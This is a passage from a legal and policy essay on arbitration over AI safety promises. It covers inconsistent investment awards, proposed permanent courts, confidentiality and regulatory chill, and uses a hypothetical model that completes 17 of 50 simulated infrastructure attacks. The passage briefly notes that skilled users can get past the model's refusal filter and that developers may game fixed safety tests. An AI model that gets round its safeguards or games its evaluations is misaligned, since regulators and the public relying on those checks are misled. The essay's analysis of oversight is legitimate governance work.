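Argentina had two versions of the necessity defence. Its investment treaty with the United States permits measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. General international law has a stricter rule, under which a state must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not contribute to that danger.

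Four ICSID tribunals considered the same treaty, the same crisis and largely the same emergency measures.

| Case | Ruling on necessity | Compensation | Result of the request to annul |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* | Rejected, 2005 | $133 million | Damages upheld in 2007 |
| *LG&E* | Accepted for about 17 months, 2006 | $57 million | No ruling |
| *Enron* | Rejected, 2007 | $106 million | Necessity ruling and damages annulled in 2010 |
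| *Sempra* | Rejected, 2007 | $128 million | Whole award annulled in 2010 |

The *CMS* tribunal treated the treaty's exception as if it contained the stricter rule, and found that Argentina had other options and had helped to cause the crisis. The *LG&E* tribunal applied the treaty's exception first. It found that the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and excused the government from paying for losses between December 2001 and April 2003. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals then returned to the *CMS* approach.

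Different arbitrators do not fully explain the split, because two of them ruled both ways on necessity. Francisco Rezek joined unanimous rulings against Argentina in *CMS* and for it in *LG&E*, and Albert Jan van den Berg signed opposite rulings in *LG&E* and *Enron*. Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired all three tribunals that rejected the defence, which suggests that the choice of chair mattered a lot. The evidence and arguments differed between cases, so an arbitrator could honestly have changed his mind, but a government trying to work out what it may do in an emergency would have learned little from these rulings.

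### Why nobody corrects the disagreement

At ICSID, arbitrators are not bound by precedent, nobody can appeal their awards, and the grounds for annulment are limited, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Updating 'Party Appointment'* (2025). Unlike an appeal, which reviews whether the tribunal got the answer right, annulment concerns whether the process was so defective that the award should not stand.

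An ICSID award can be annulled only if the tribunal was improperly formed, one of its members was corrupt, it manifestly exceeded its powers, it seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure, or it gave no reasons. A new three-person committee decides each request and then dissolves. In *CMS* the committee found that the tribunal had made manifest errors of law about necessity. It said that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award, but left the damages in place because it was not such a court. Three years later the *Sempra* committee treated a very similar error as a manifest excess of powers and annulled the whole award, so the procedure for correcting tribunals had become inconsistent too.

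Annulment is also rare and slow. Behn and colleagues report that of 158 ICSID awards made between January 2011 and 2018, committees annulled five, each only in part. Committees take 1.91 years on average to decide. Tribunals sometimes still cite annulled awards.

In a strictly ad hoc case, no committee reviews the award. Only the courts at the seat can do so, and they do not normally rehear the dispute. Two tribunals could therefore interpret the same safety promise in opposite ways, and both awards would probably stand.

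### How often tribunals disagree

There is no reliable rate of inconsistency, because calculating one requires a judgment about which cases are alike. Behn and colleagues surveyed the research and found mixed results. Scholars who read large numbers of awards find that tribunals mostly agree on whether they may hear a claim, but disagree much more over the main protections for investors, the calculation of damages and challenges to arbitrators. In 49 cases about environmental measures, the outcomes followed a fairly consistent pattern, with some outliers in the reasoning.

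Tribunals can create problems even when they agree. They consistently let indirect shareholders bring claims under treaties that define investment broadly, which makes it easier for several owners of one company to bring the same dispute more than once.

Defenders of the system argue that tribunals have built up an informal body of precedent. Since 2005, about 90 percent of awards that cite anything have cited earlier arbitral awards. Alec Stone Sweet and Florian Grisel attribute this partly to the small group of elite arbitrators, at least one of whom usually sits on any tribunal. If they are right, the narrow pool that critics of party appointment worry about also helps keep awards consistent, and a roster full of newcomers might produce less consistent ones.

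Citations are fairly weak evidence of agreement, though, since a tribunal may cite an award to reject it. They can also mislead, as most of the 4,531 citations that Wolfgang Alschner examined linked awards made under very dissimilar treaties. Tribunals seem to put agreeing with one another ahead of interpreting each treaty on its own terms, whereas governments have said they care more about correctness.

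Some scholars think inconsistent awards matter less when the law sets a broad standard, such as "fair and equitable treatment", than when it sets a precise rule, because drafters of a standard intend to leave arbitrators some discretion. For a safety promise, I expect that discretion to cause most of the trouble.

### Two readings of "adequate safeguards"

Suppose the developer's licences in Country A and Country B both contain an exception that allows it to release a model that completes more than 10 of the 50 attacks if "adequate safeguards" are in place. The developer adds a filter that refuses requests for help with attacking power and water systems. Outside testers report that a skilled user can get round the filter in an afternoon.

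Residents of both countries bring claims. The tribunal in Country A decides that safeguards are adequate if they match what other developers use, and dismisses the claim. The tribunal in Country B decides that safeguards must withstand a skilled user trying to defeat them, and orders the developer to withdraw the model from Country B.

The developer can obey both awards by improving the filter everywhere, but it would be cheaper to leave Country B and change nothing in Country A. If it does, Country B's residents gain very little from winning their case, because an attacker can use the model from Country A against Country B's water supply. The laxer ruling effectively sets the level of protection in both countries.

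The laxer ruling would also help the developer with its next model. The award in Country B binds only the parties, and in Country C, where the licence has the same wording, the developer can point to the tribunal that accepted its interpretation. If three tribunals decide independently and each is equally likely to interpret the phrase strictly or loosely, the chance that at least one interprets it loosely is seven in eight.

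Conflicting awards could work against the developer if tribunals had the power to order a worldwide withdrawal. A tribunal that dismisses a claim does not require the developer to keep selling the model, so a single strict order could prevail over any number of lax rulings. This depends on the licence allowing such a wide order and on the courts of Country A enforcing it. A government licensing sales in its own territory may not be able to secure either.

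### Remedies short of a permanent court

Precise drafting would prevent some of these disputes. The licences could require the filter to block at least 95 of 100 attempts by outside testers, instead of requiring it to be adequate. But developers may learn to pass a fixed test without making the model much safer, so somebody would have to update the test.

Governments can also settle the meaning of a phrase themselves. In July 2001, after some tribunals had read "fair and equitable treatment" in NAFTA more broadly than the United States, Canada and Mexico wanted, the three governments issued an interpretation that bound tribunals. One tribunal with a case under way doubted whether this was an interpretation or a disguised amendment, and the governments, as respondents, did have an interest in losing fewer cases. A safety regulator would have less of a conflict, because the developer would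 be the respondent. Country B could reserve the power to publish binding guidance on adequate safeguards, preferably applying only to later releases.

Related cases could also go to the same arbitrators, as happened in Yukos. The Czech government could block this in *Lauder* and *CME* because using the same arbitrators required both sides' consent. A licence could give that consent in advance. But Country A would have to include a matching clause in its own licence, and the two governments would have to agree on who appoints the tribunal.

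For a single country, the simplest remedy for conflicting awards may be an appeal to its ordinary courts. Under the English Arbitration Act 1996, a party can ask the High Court for permission to appeal on a question of English law, unless the parties have excluded such appeals. The court can grant permission if the tribunal was obviously wrong, or if the question is of general public importance and the tribunal's answer is open to serious doubt. The meaning of "adequate safeguards" in a national licence would very likely be a question of general public importance. The court's answer would guide every later tribunal applying the same law. It would not bind tribunals in other countries, which is the main reason to consider an international court.

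### UNCITRAL's draft courts

Governments have been negotiating reforms to investor-state arbitration in UNCITRAL's Working Group III since 2017. In September 2025 the group agreed to prepare separate founding documents for two permanent bodies, one to hear cases and one to hear appeals.

Under UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025), member states would nominate candidates and a committee of about seven people would check their qualifications. Member states would then elect the judges by secret ballot, with a two-thirds majority. Judges would receive a salary and serve a single nine-year term. These rules would remove most of the problems with party appointment.

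The appeal body would have similar judges. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) would let a party appeal on the ground that the first tribunal had misinterpreted or misapplied the law, or had made a manifest error about the facts. Three judges, perhaps chosen at random, would hear the appeal and could change the award or send it back. The body's president could assign similar appeals to the same three judges. The errors in *CMS* would have been grounds for appeal, and a ruling in that case might have settled the question before *Enron* and *Sempra*.

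The draft would cause a serious problem in safety cases because an award can't be enforced while an appeal is pending. The loser has 120 days to appeal, and the judges should decide within 180 days of the last written submission. If the developer and the judges both used all their time, the final ruling would be delayed by 300 days plus the time taken for submissions, and the developer could keep its model on the market for most of that period. An appeal system for AI safety would have to leave orders to halt a model in force during the appeal.

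These courts would not hear the residents' claim in any case. The group wants to limit them to investment disputes, and the working definition covers disputes between an investor and a state. If Country B banned the model and the developer sued, the case might go to the new court, provided both countries had accepted its jurisdiction under their treaty. Country B might then be able to counterclaim over the broken safety promise, since IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* reports that governments agreed in early 2026 on a broad scope for counterclaims. The group is also considering whether to include contract disputes, which might cover a licence.

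The drafts are still far from finished. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that at the March session governments had not decided whether they wanted the courts at all, and were negotiating without committing to join. They disagreed about whether the new court should replace arbitration under the treaties it covers or be an extra option. Several delegations thought exclusive jurisdiction was necessary to get the full benefit of a permanent court. This seems right, because an optional court would leave claimants free to look for a more favourable tribunal. Most delegations nevertheless felt that the court's jurisdiction should be exclusive only where both parties to a treaty had expressly agreed to it.

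In July 2026 UNCITRAL adopted 11 procedural rules for investor-state cases and approved the statute of an advisory centre that will help poorer countries defend themselves. It left the two courts for the following year, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre that attended as an observer. Governments could not agree whether to put the advisory centre in Bangkok or Rabat. Singapore has already put itself forward as host of the permanent tribunal, Lum reported in August in *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes* (2026).

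Negotiators plan to complete the reform of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) in 2027, according to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*. Investors filed more than 500 new treaty cases between the start of the reform talks and September 2025, according to CCSI's *Process & Power Imbalances Exposed*.

### The European Union's investment courts

The EU has tried to create permanent courts through its own agreements. CETA, its trade agreement with Canada signed in 2016, provides for a tribunal of 15 members, five each from the EU, Canada and other countries. They would hear cases in groups of three, and a separate tribunal would hear appeals on law and on manifest errors of fact. The EU's investment agreements with Singapore and Vietnam, signed in 2018 and 2019, contain similar courts.

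None of these courts has heard a case. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since 2017, but its investment court cannot operate until every EU member state ratifies the agreement. At the end of 2025, about ten of the 27 had not ratified it. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the country could not ratify under its law as it then stood, partly because Irish courts would have had to enforce awards with almost no power to review them. A government asked to give an international AI court similar powers could face the same objection at home.

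These courts would also be separate, so the Canadian court could interpret "fair and equitable treatment" one way and the Vietnamese court another, with no higher body to resolve the conflict. This is one reason the EU wants a single multilateral court.

### The WTO's appeal body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a working appeal system for more than 20 years. When one country accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel formed for that dispute gives a first ruling. From 1995 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, renewable once. Its rulings gave governments a fairly stable interpretation of the rules.

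Appointments to the WTO Appellate Body required consensus, so a single country could block them. In 2016 the United States opposed the reappointment of a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, over rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, two short of the three needed to hear an appeal. The United States has since blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

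The United States argued that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments never accepted and treated its own past rulings as precedents that panels had to follow. A court that succeeds in imposing one consistent interpretation gives a powerful country that dislikes the interpretation a reason to attack the court.

Panels still operate. In November 2026 Brazil asked for one to examine additional American duties on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But a country that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. If Brazil wins, the United States could do the same.

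In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They agreed in advance to send appeals among themselves to three arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, but not the United States.

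The arrangement is encouraging for countries that want common rules on AI, because willing governments set it up within months, without a new court building or treaty. A few countries could follow this model by putting the same arbitration clause in their licences and naming one panel to hear all appeals. But the arrangement does not bind countries that stay out, and the leading AI developers are American.

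### Who would elect the judges, and who would pay

Investors' main objection to the UNCITRAL design is that states would choose all the judges even though states are the defendants. In a safety court, the developer would be the defendant, and residents might instead fear the influence of the developer's home government. Electing judges by a two-thirds majority would stop one country from emptying the court by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the Appellate Body. A ban on reappointment would stop governments from punishing judges by denying them a second term, as happened to Chang.

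The court's budget would be easier to attack. Under the UNCITRAL drafts, if member states cannot reach consensus on a budget, they need a four-fifths majority to pass it. If all 30 members of a court voted, seven could block it.

A permanent court also costs money when it has no cases. The group wants fees from the parties to cover most of the cost eventually, with governments paying more at the start. Arbitrators and administration cost roughly $1 million in a typical investor-state case. A safety court that cost $10 million a year would need about ten cases a year to match that cost per case, and residents could not afford their share. Governments would have to subsidise it, and their funding can be unreliable. The United Nations was so short of cash at the March session that the first day went ahead without interpreters.

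The court also could not open until enough countries had ratified its statute. Some delegations want the UNCITRAL court to begin with 10 to 30 ratifications, so that it can start work and attract more countries. Other delegations want 60, 75 or more, because a small group of countries would otherwise choose the first judges. The ICSID Convention needed 20 and took effect about 19 months after it opened for signature in 1965. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created a permanent tribunal, needed 60 and took almost 12 years.

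Even then, the court's orders might be harder to enforce than an ordinary award. Delegations disagreed about whether countries outside the court would have to enforce its decisions under the New York Convention, because judges elected by states are arguably not arbitrators. In 1989 a US appeals court enforced an award of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal under the Convention, but the parties' governments had set up that tribunal as an arbitration. Delegations also considered having member countries automatically enforce only orders to pay money. An order to withdraw a model would still bind the developer, but the residents could not count on a foreign court to enforce it.

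## Secrecy: what the public could learn from a safety dispute

A tribunal cannot follow an unpublished award, so secrecy is one reason awards conflict. Secrecy would also limit what the people at risk from a dangerous model could find out about it.

Lawyers use "confidential" loosely for several things. A hearing is private if outsiders cannot attend. Documents are confidential if the participants may not pass them on. The award may also go unpublished, and sometimes outsiders do not know that the case exists. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a tribunal can hear a case in private and then publish its full reasons.

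### The default in ad hoc arbitration

The UNCITRAL arbitration rules (2021) close hearings to the public unless the parties agree to open them. The award stays unpublished unless all the parties consent, although a party may disclose it to comply with a legal duty or protect a legal right. Nobody has to register the case, so it may leave no public trace. The rules impose no general duty to keep documents confidential, so that question depends on the parties' contract and the law of the seat.

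English courts imply a duty of confidentiality in arbitration. Mondaq's *UK International Arbitration Confidentiality* traces the duty to a 1997 case, *Ali Shipping v. Shipyard Trogir*, and notes that judges have since questioned the reasoning behind it but not the duty itself. According to InsureReinsure's *The English Court of Appeal Considers the Confidentiality of Documents* (2008), a party may disclose material with consent or a court's permission, to protect its own legitimate interests, or where justice or the public interest requires it.

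The duty of confidentiality would bind the residents too. If they learned during the arbitration how the model had attacked a simulated water system, they could warn their neighbours only by relying on the public-interest exception, and nobody knows exactly how far it extends. The Law Commission's *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023) considered writing a default rule on confidentiality into English legislation but advised against it, because kinds of arbitration vary too much for one rule. It accepted that there was room for debate about how open some public procurement disputes should be.

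Australia's courts took a different view in *Esso v. Plowman* (1995), which Pryles describes in *Confidentiality*. Gas producers wanted two utilities, owned wholly or largely by the state of Victoria, to pay more because of a new tax. The producers would not hand over the supporting figures unless the utilities promised to keep them even from the state's government. The energy minister sued, and the High Court held by four to one that a private hearing does not make the documents confidential. Parties who want confidentiality must write it into their contract.

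The court made an exception for documents that an arbitrator forces a party to produce. Those stay confidential, subject to the public's legitimate interest in the affairs of public authorities. A developer's test logs would probably fall within the exception, and a developer is not a public authority. One judge, Brennan, would have allowed disclosure more broadly, wherever a party had a duty to satisfy a public interest that went beyond curiosity. So even in Australia, the residents could not be sure they had the right to publish the logs.

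Businesses have reasons to prefer secrecy. Pryles cites a 1991–92 survey in which more than 60 percent of participants in international arbitration rated confidentiality a highly relevant or significant advantage. Only a neutral forum and enforcement by treaty ranked higher.

### Which investor-state cases stay secret

ICSID publishes the names of the parties when it registers a case. A communications firm found that the media had covered 87 percent of the 55 cases registered in 2024 by the time they were filed, according to The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn*. The outcome of a case has been much easier to keep secret than its existence.

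Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor (2016), in *Predictability Versus Flexibility*, examined the 246 investment cases that ended at ICSID between 1972 and early 2012. Two-fifths of them had no official public record of whether the government was liable or what the parties had agreed. Settlements made up 64 percent of the secret cases. Either side could keep an award secret without the other's agreement, usually by saying so at the first meeting with the tribunal.

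Secrecy was more common in disputes over mines, power plants, roads and other investments that last for decades. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that an investor and a government who must keep working together need room to make concessions that would embarrass them in public. Secrecy was also more common when the government had publicly lost earlier cases. The researchers' model predicts a secret outcome in less than 14 percent of cases for an otherwise average government with no public losses, more than 60 percent after two, and nearly all after four.

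The study counts a case as a secret settlement even if the parties dropped it, so some of the missing outcomes may never have existed. The data also don't show which side asked for secrecy, so the link with past losses does not prove that governments were hiding defeats. But both patterns would be worrying in AI safety. A developer and the regulator that licenses it expect to deal with each other for years, and a developer that had just lost one case in public would have an obvious reason to keep the next one secret.

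Publicity can also change the result of a case. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that Siemens, the German engineering company, had to abandon an award against Argentina after public scrutiny revealed that it had won its contracts through corruption.

### Reforms and their limits

ICSID's founding treaty forbids it to publish an award without the parties' consent. *Some Highlights of the Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2022) describes how ICSID has worked around this in stages. From 1984 it could publish excerpts of the legal reasoning, and from 2006 it had to. Since 2022 it has treated the parties as consenting to full publication unless one objects within 60 days.

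UNCITRAL went further with its Transparency Rules, which took effect in April 2014. They require open hearings and publication of the main documents, and the parties cannot opt out when the rules apply through a treaty (UNCITRAL, 2014). The table compares the Transparency Rules with the two sets of arbitration rules.

| | UNCITRAL arbitration rules alone | ICSID rules of 2022 | UNCITRAL Transparency Rules |
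|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the case | No public register | Public register | Published at the start |
| Written arguments | Depends on the contract and the seat | Each side can have its own published | Published |
| Hearings | Closed unless the parties agree | Open unless a party objects | Open |
| Award | Published only if the parties agree | Published unless a party objects, then excerpts | Published |

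The Transparency Rules apply automatically only to cases brought under both UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and an investment treaty concluded since 1 April 2014, and most claims rely on older treaties. The Mauritius Convention extends the rules to older treaties if the countries concerned have joined it. Only nine countries and the European Union have done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany signed it in March 2015 but have not ratified it. The EU joined in September 2025, but excluded Energy Charter Treaty claims against member states that have not joined themselves, unless those states agree.

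*Transparency in investment treaty arbitration* (Shirlow, 2025) describes a steady move towards openness from treaties and rules that used to require confidentiality or ignore the subject. Published awards have let tribunals draw on one another's decisions, which helped create the informal precedent described earlier. But Hafner-Burton and colleagues estimated that cases filed from 1995 onwards had about a 35 percent chance of ending in secret, and cases filed from 2005 onwards about 50 percent, although ICSID had been pressing for openness throughout. Their data end before the Transparency Rules and the 2022 ICSID rules, which may have worked better.

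None of these reforms would help the residents in the deployment case, because their claim is based on a licence. UNCITRAL's arbitration rules include the Transparency Rules only for investor-state cases under treaties. Country B would have to copy the relevant provisions into its licences.

### Why secrecy costs more when the public is at risk

A safety dispute may contain a warning that outsiders could use, unlike a dispute over a late shipment, where the two companies bear nearly all the loss. If the water company in Country B knew what kind of attack the model had carried out, it could disconnect vulnerable equipment. A regulator in Country C could test the model before approving it, and other developers could check whether their own models had the same ability.

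This kind of secrecy has harmed American drivers. In the 1990s the tyre maker Firestone settled lawsuits over treads that peeled off at speed, often on terms that kept the evidence secret. Firestone did not recall the tyres until 2000, and federal regulators eventually linked them to 271 deaths. Those were court cases, so moving safety disputes from arbitration to the courts would not be enough to prevent secret settlements.

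Secrecy also deprives later claimants of precedent. If a tribunal ruled in private that the developer's filter was not an adequate safeguard, residents of the next country would have to prove the point again, and the developer's lawyers would have prepared for the argument that beat them the first time. *Against Secrecy* (Hafner-Burton, Puig and Victor, 2017) makes a similar complaint about settlements in international law, extending the legal scholar Owen Fiss's argument that private settlement loses the public benefits of open judgment.

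Even when tribunals publish documents, the public may not understand them. Shirlow quotes Chile's comment to UNCITRAL that disclosed documents are too long and legalistic for the public to understand. To address this problem, the tribunal in *Glamis Gold v. United States* added a public summary to its 2009 award. Requiring such a summary would be sensible in safety cases.

### What should stay closed

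Some of the evidence in the deployment case would be dangerous to publish. The 50 simulated attacks and the model's successful answers could serve as instructions for attacking real water and power systems. Publishing the tasks would also spoil the test, since developers could train later models to fail or refuse it. In a case about biological weapons, the records might describe how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

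The model's weights should never enter the published record. The developer also has a fair claim to protect its training methods from rivals, and an employee who gives evidence against it may need anonymity.

Scientific journals faced a similar choice in 2011, when an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two studies on making bird flu spread between mammals but leave out the methods. The recommendation depended on a system for sharing the methods with only the scientists who needed them, and officials could not find a practical one in time. After seeing revised versions, the board dropped its objection, and both studies appeared in 2012.

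### Separating the reasons from the dangerous details

A licence could require tribunals to publish their reasons with dangerous passages removed. Much would depend on how it defined what to remove. The list of protected information in ICSID's *Chapter X* covers confidential business information and anything whose disclosure would aggravate the dispute, and a developer could argue that a bad test score is both. The licence should let the tribunal withhold only details that would help someone carry out an attack, copy the developer's technology or identify a protected witness. The score and the tribunal's reason for finding a breach should always be public.

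Somebody neutral also has to apply the definition. Under the Transparency Rules, the tribunal decides after consulting the parties. But a tribunal of three lawyers may not know which details would help an attacker, and an ad hoc tribunal dissolves after the case, so it could not handle later public requests to see more. A better choice would be a technical expert, perhaps from a government laboratory, whom the licence names in advance and who stays in place after the case ends.

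The Transparency Rules also contain a loophole. If the tribunal refuses to redact a document, the party that voluntarily introduced it may withdraw it from the record. A developer could submit favourable test data, then withdraw it after learning that the public would see it. Documents the tribunal had ordered it to produce would stay on the record, so the tribunal should order production of the test logs at the start.

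The residents need to see enough of the closed evidence to argue about it. Their own expert could examine it after signing an undertaking not to disclose it. In British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate examines secret evidence on behalf of a person who cannot see it, but usually cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. The residents' expert would face the same restriction.

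Regulators could receive the unredacted material. American patent law offers a model for ensuring this. A patent holder must notify the Patent Office of any arbitral award about the patent, and nobody can enforce the award until the Office receives the notice. That sanction would have no effect when the developer won, because the developer would have no award to enforce, so in safety cases the duty to notify should fall on the presiding arbitrator. Compulsory notice is the most useful of these measures when the evidence is too dangerous to publish, but the least useful when the regulator does not want the information.

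Outsiders could also submit written arguments, called amicus briefs, without becoming parties. The Transparency Rules let a tribunal accept briefs from people with a significant interest who would add something new, and require applicants to disclose their funding and their links to the parties. The water company in Country B, for example, could explain how long it needed to repair its systems. Such briefs can give a tribunal useful facts, but they are a poor substitute for a right to bring a claim. Shirlow reports that tribunals now regularly accept them, but that they have had a limited effect on decisions.

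### What the public would learn in the deployment case

Suppose Country B's licence requires the reasons for an award to be published with redactions, and names a neutral expert to decide on the redactions within 14 days of the award. The testing firm reports on 1 March 2027. The residents need two weeks to find lawyers, and they file their claim on the day of the release. An emergency arbitrator rules a week later, and a tribunal under the expedited rules makes its award after the normal maximum of six months.

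| Date in 2027 | What becomes public | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The score of 17 out of 50, the limit of 10, and the developer's objection to the testers' tools | The tasks and the model's answers |
| 15 March | The residents' claim and the order they want | Nothing |
| 22 March | The emergency order, with brief reasons | Which attacks succeeded |
| 24 April | The arbitrators' names and their ties to the industry | Nothing |
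| August | The written arguments and a broadcast of the hearing | The session on attack methods |
| 24 October | The result and the final order | The reasons, for up to 14 days |
| 7 November | The reasons and a short summary | Attack methods and trade secrets |

Regulators and water and power companies in both countries would receive a fuller report on 1 March, giving them two weeks to prepare before anyone could use the model. Announcing the score might attract attackers, but attackers could discover the model's abilities by trying it, whereas a water company is unlikely to run its own tests.

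The published reasons could still be informative. If the tribunal's expert reran the test without the extra tools and the model completed 12 attacks, the award could report both scores and conclude that the developer had broken its promise either way. If the model completed only eight, the ruling would depend on whether the tools were a fair part of the test. The tribunal would have to describe the tools in general terms, for instance as software that let the model run programs on another computer. Residents of Country C could rely on that reasoning without seeing any of the attacks.

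Other rules would release less information, and much later. Under ICSID's procedure, a developer that waited until the last day to object could delay publication until 21 May 2028, and the public would then get only excerpts. The International Chamber of Commerce, which administers many commercial arbitrations, waits at least two years before publishing an award and lets either party object, according to Daily Jus' *Increased Transparency Under the New ICSID Rules* (2022). Under UNCITRAL's ordinary rules, the developer could keep the reasons unpublished indefinitely by refusing consent.

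The developer could also pay the residents to drop the case in April, before the tribunal's expert had tested anything. The Transparency Rules do not list settlement agreements among the documents that must be published, and both arbitrations under the Bangladesh Accord ended in settlements. Country B's licence could require the parties to publish any terms about the model or its safeguards, but let them keep the amount paid private. The licence should also let the expert finish the test and report to the regulators, even if the residents settle.

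## Regulatory chill: how arbitration could restrain governments that regulate AI

Suppose Country B bans the new model in response to its release, and the developer's lawyers threaten the government with a claim under an investment treaty. The government can keep the ban and risk paying damages, or let the model back on the market with weaker conditions. Backing down because of the threat would be regulatory chill, in which a government delays, weakens or drops a public-interest measure for fear of a claim.

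The political scientist Kyla Tienhaara has described several forms of regulatory chill. Officials may avoid a whole field of regulation because they expect claims there. A government may retreat after a specific threat, as Country B might, or hold back because an investor has sued another government over a similar measure.

Regulatory chill is hard to prove because the main evidence would be a law that nobody passed. Governments rarely publish their legal advice, and a minister who drops a bill usually has other reasons too, such as cost or lobbying. Interviews can help. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed dozens of people with inside knowledge of Canadian policymaking and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for trade and investment law. But Christine Côté, who studied Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation, found no sign that the threat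 of claims had reduced it.

Investment treaties are meant to deter some government measures. A government that plans to ban a foreign company's product to help a local rival ought to hesitate. Critics object to regulatory chill when it stops a measure that the government had good reason to take.

### Tobacco packaging

In April 2010 Australia announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in drab packs without logos. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in February 2011, and the subsidiary then brought a claim under a 1993 treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, claiming billions of Australian dollars in losses. Australia kept the law, and in December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case, ruling that the company had abused the treaty by restructuring when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia had spent about A$24 million on its defence and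 recovered roughly half.

Philip Morris had also brought a claim for about $25 million against Uruguay in 2010, over rules that required health warnings on 80 percent of each pack and limited each brand to a single variety. The government reportedly considered softening the rules but kept them after Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help with the legal costs. Uruguay won in July 2016, and the tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs.

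New Zealand is the usual example of regulatory chill spreading from one country to another. In February 2013 its government said it would introduce plain tobacco packaging but wait to see how the legal challenges against Australia turned out. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost, and it took effect in March 2018.

This is unusually good evidence because New Zealand's government publicly gave its reason for waiting. But it does not isolate the effect of investor-state arbitration, since several countries were also challenging Australia's law at the World Trade Organization. Ireland and Britain both passed plain-packaging laws in March 2015, while the claim against Australia was pending. New Zealand could have done the same, but chose to let a larger country take the risk.

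### Power stations and an oil field

In 2008 the city of Hamburg gave the Swedish energy company Vattenfall a permit for a coal-fired power station at Moorburg, with strict limits on its use of water from the river Elbe. Vattenfall brought a claim against Germany in 2009 under the Energy Charter Treaty. It sought €1.4 billion by most accounts, though UNCTAD's list of cases involving Sweden gives the figure in dollars. The parties settled in March 2011, and Hamburg issued a new permit with looser conditions.

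Moorburg is often cited as a case of a government backing down under threat of arbitration, and the sequence of events fits. But Vattenfall was also challenging the permit in a German court and might have won there. The looser permit also faced legal review, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had authorised the plant without properly assessing its effect on protected fish.

Vattenfall brought a second claim in 2012, after Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations. The company sought €4.7 billion, and UNCTAD records a settlement of €1.425 billion in 2021. The claim made the policy more expensive, although Germany's Constitutional Court had separately ruled that the energy companies were owed some compensation. It did not stop the closures, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023.

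Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to develop a field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy banned new drilling within 12 nautical miles of the shore at the end of 2015 and refused the company a production licence. Italy then left the Energy Charter Treaty, but Rockhopper could still bring a claim because the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. In August 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million plus interest, several times what it had spent on the project.

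In June 2025 an ICSID committee annulled the whole award because Rockhopper's appointed arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The annulment did not settle whether Italy was entitled to ban the drilling, and ICSID's rules let the company bring the same claim before a new tribunal, so other governments considering such a ban learned little about their own legal position.

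### What the statistical studies found

Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) used the tobacco cases to test whether chill spreads across borders. She compared the kinds of tobacco rule that Philip Morris had challenged with kinds it had left alone. While the cases were pending, governments elsewhere were slower to adopt the challenged rules, but not the others. The comparison helps rule out a general loss of interest in tobacco control, which would have slowed adoption of both. The findings also suggest that the effect is limited to the measure in dispute and may fade once a tribunal has ruled.

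Tarald Berge and Axel Berger (2021) studied whether governments across many countries passed fewer environmental rules after investors had sued them. Governments with capable bureaucracies tended to regulate less after a claim, while those with weaker ones showed no such response. A plausible explanation is that a ministry has to understand a legal risk before it can react to it. If so, the countries best equipped to regulate AI may also be the most easily deterred by arbitration claims.

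Tienhaara and colleagues (2022) estimated that governments might have to pay foreign investors up to $340 billion if they cancelled oil and gas projects to meet climate targets. They reached this figure by matching a database of planned projects with the treaties that protect those investors. The estimate assumes that investors would bring claims and win them, and it does not show that any government has dropped a climate policy.

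Sceptics reply that governments win more of the decided cases than they lose and keep regulating. The tobacco cases support this view, as do the restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei described below. But win rates leave out disputes in which the government gave way before a case began, and a government that wins may still have to pay millions for its defence. On balance, the evidence suggests that chill is real but narrower than critics often imply. It usually delays a measure or changes its terms, and it affects new kinds of regulation most because no tribunal has yet ruled on them.

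Rules on frontier AI are new in exactly this way.

### The case that AI rules could prompt claims

Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (2026) that claims over AI regulation are very likely, if not already happening. The paper describes two main routes for such claims.

One possible claim is unfair treatment. A developer invests in a country that has no AI rules, and the government later passes strict ones that raise the developer's costs. The developer could argue that it relied on the old law and that the change frustrated its legitimate expectations, which many tribunals treat as the core of "fair and equitable treatment". Eftekhar lists measures that might lead to such a claim, including blocking an AI platform, revoking a licence, or making a developer replace its data centre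 equipment with greener equipment.

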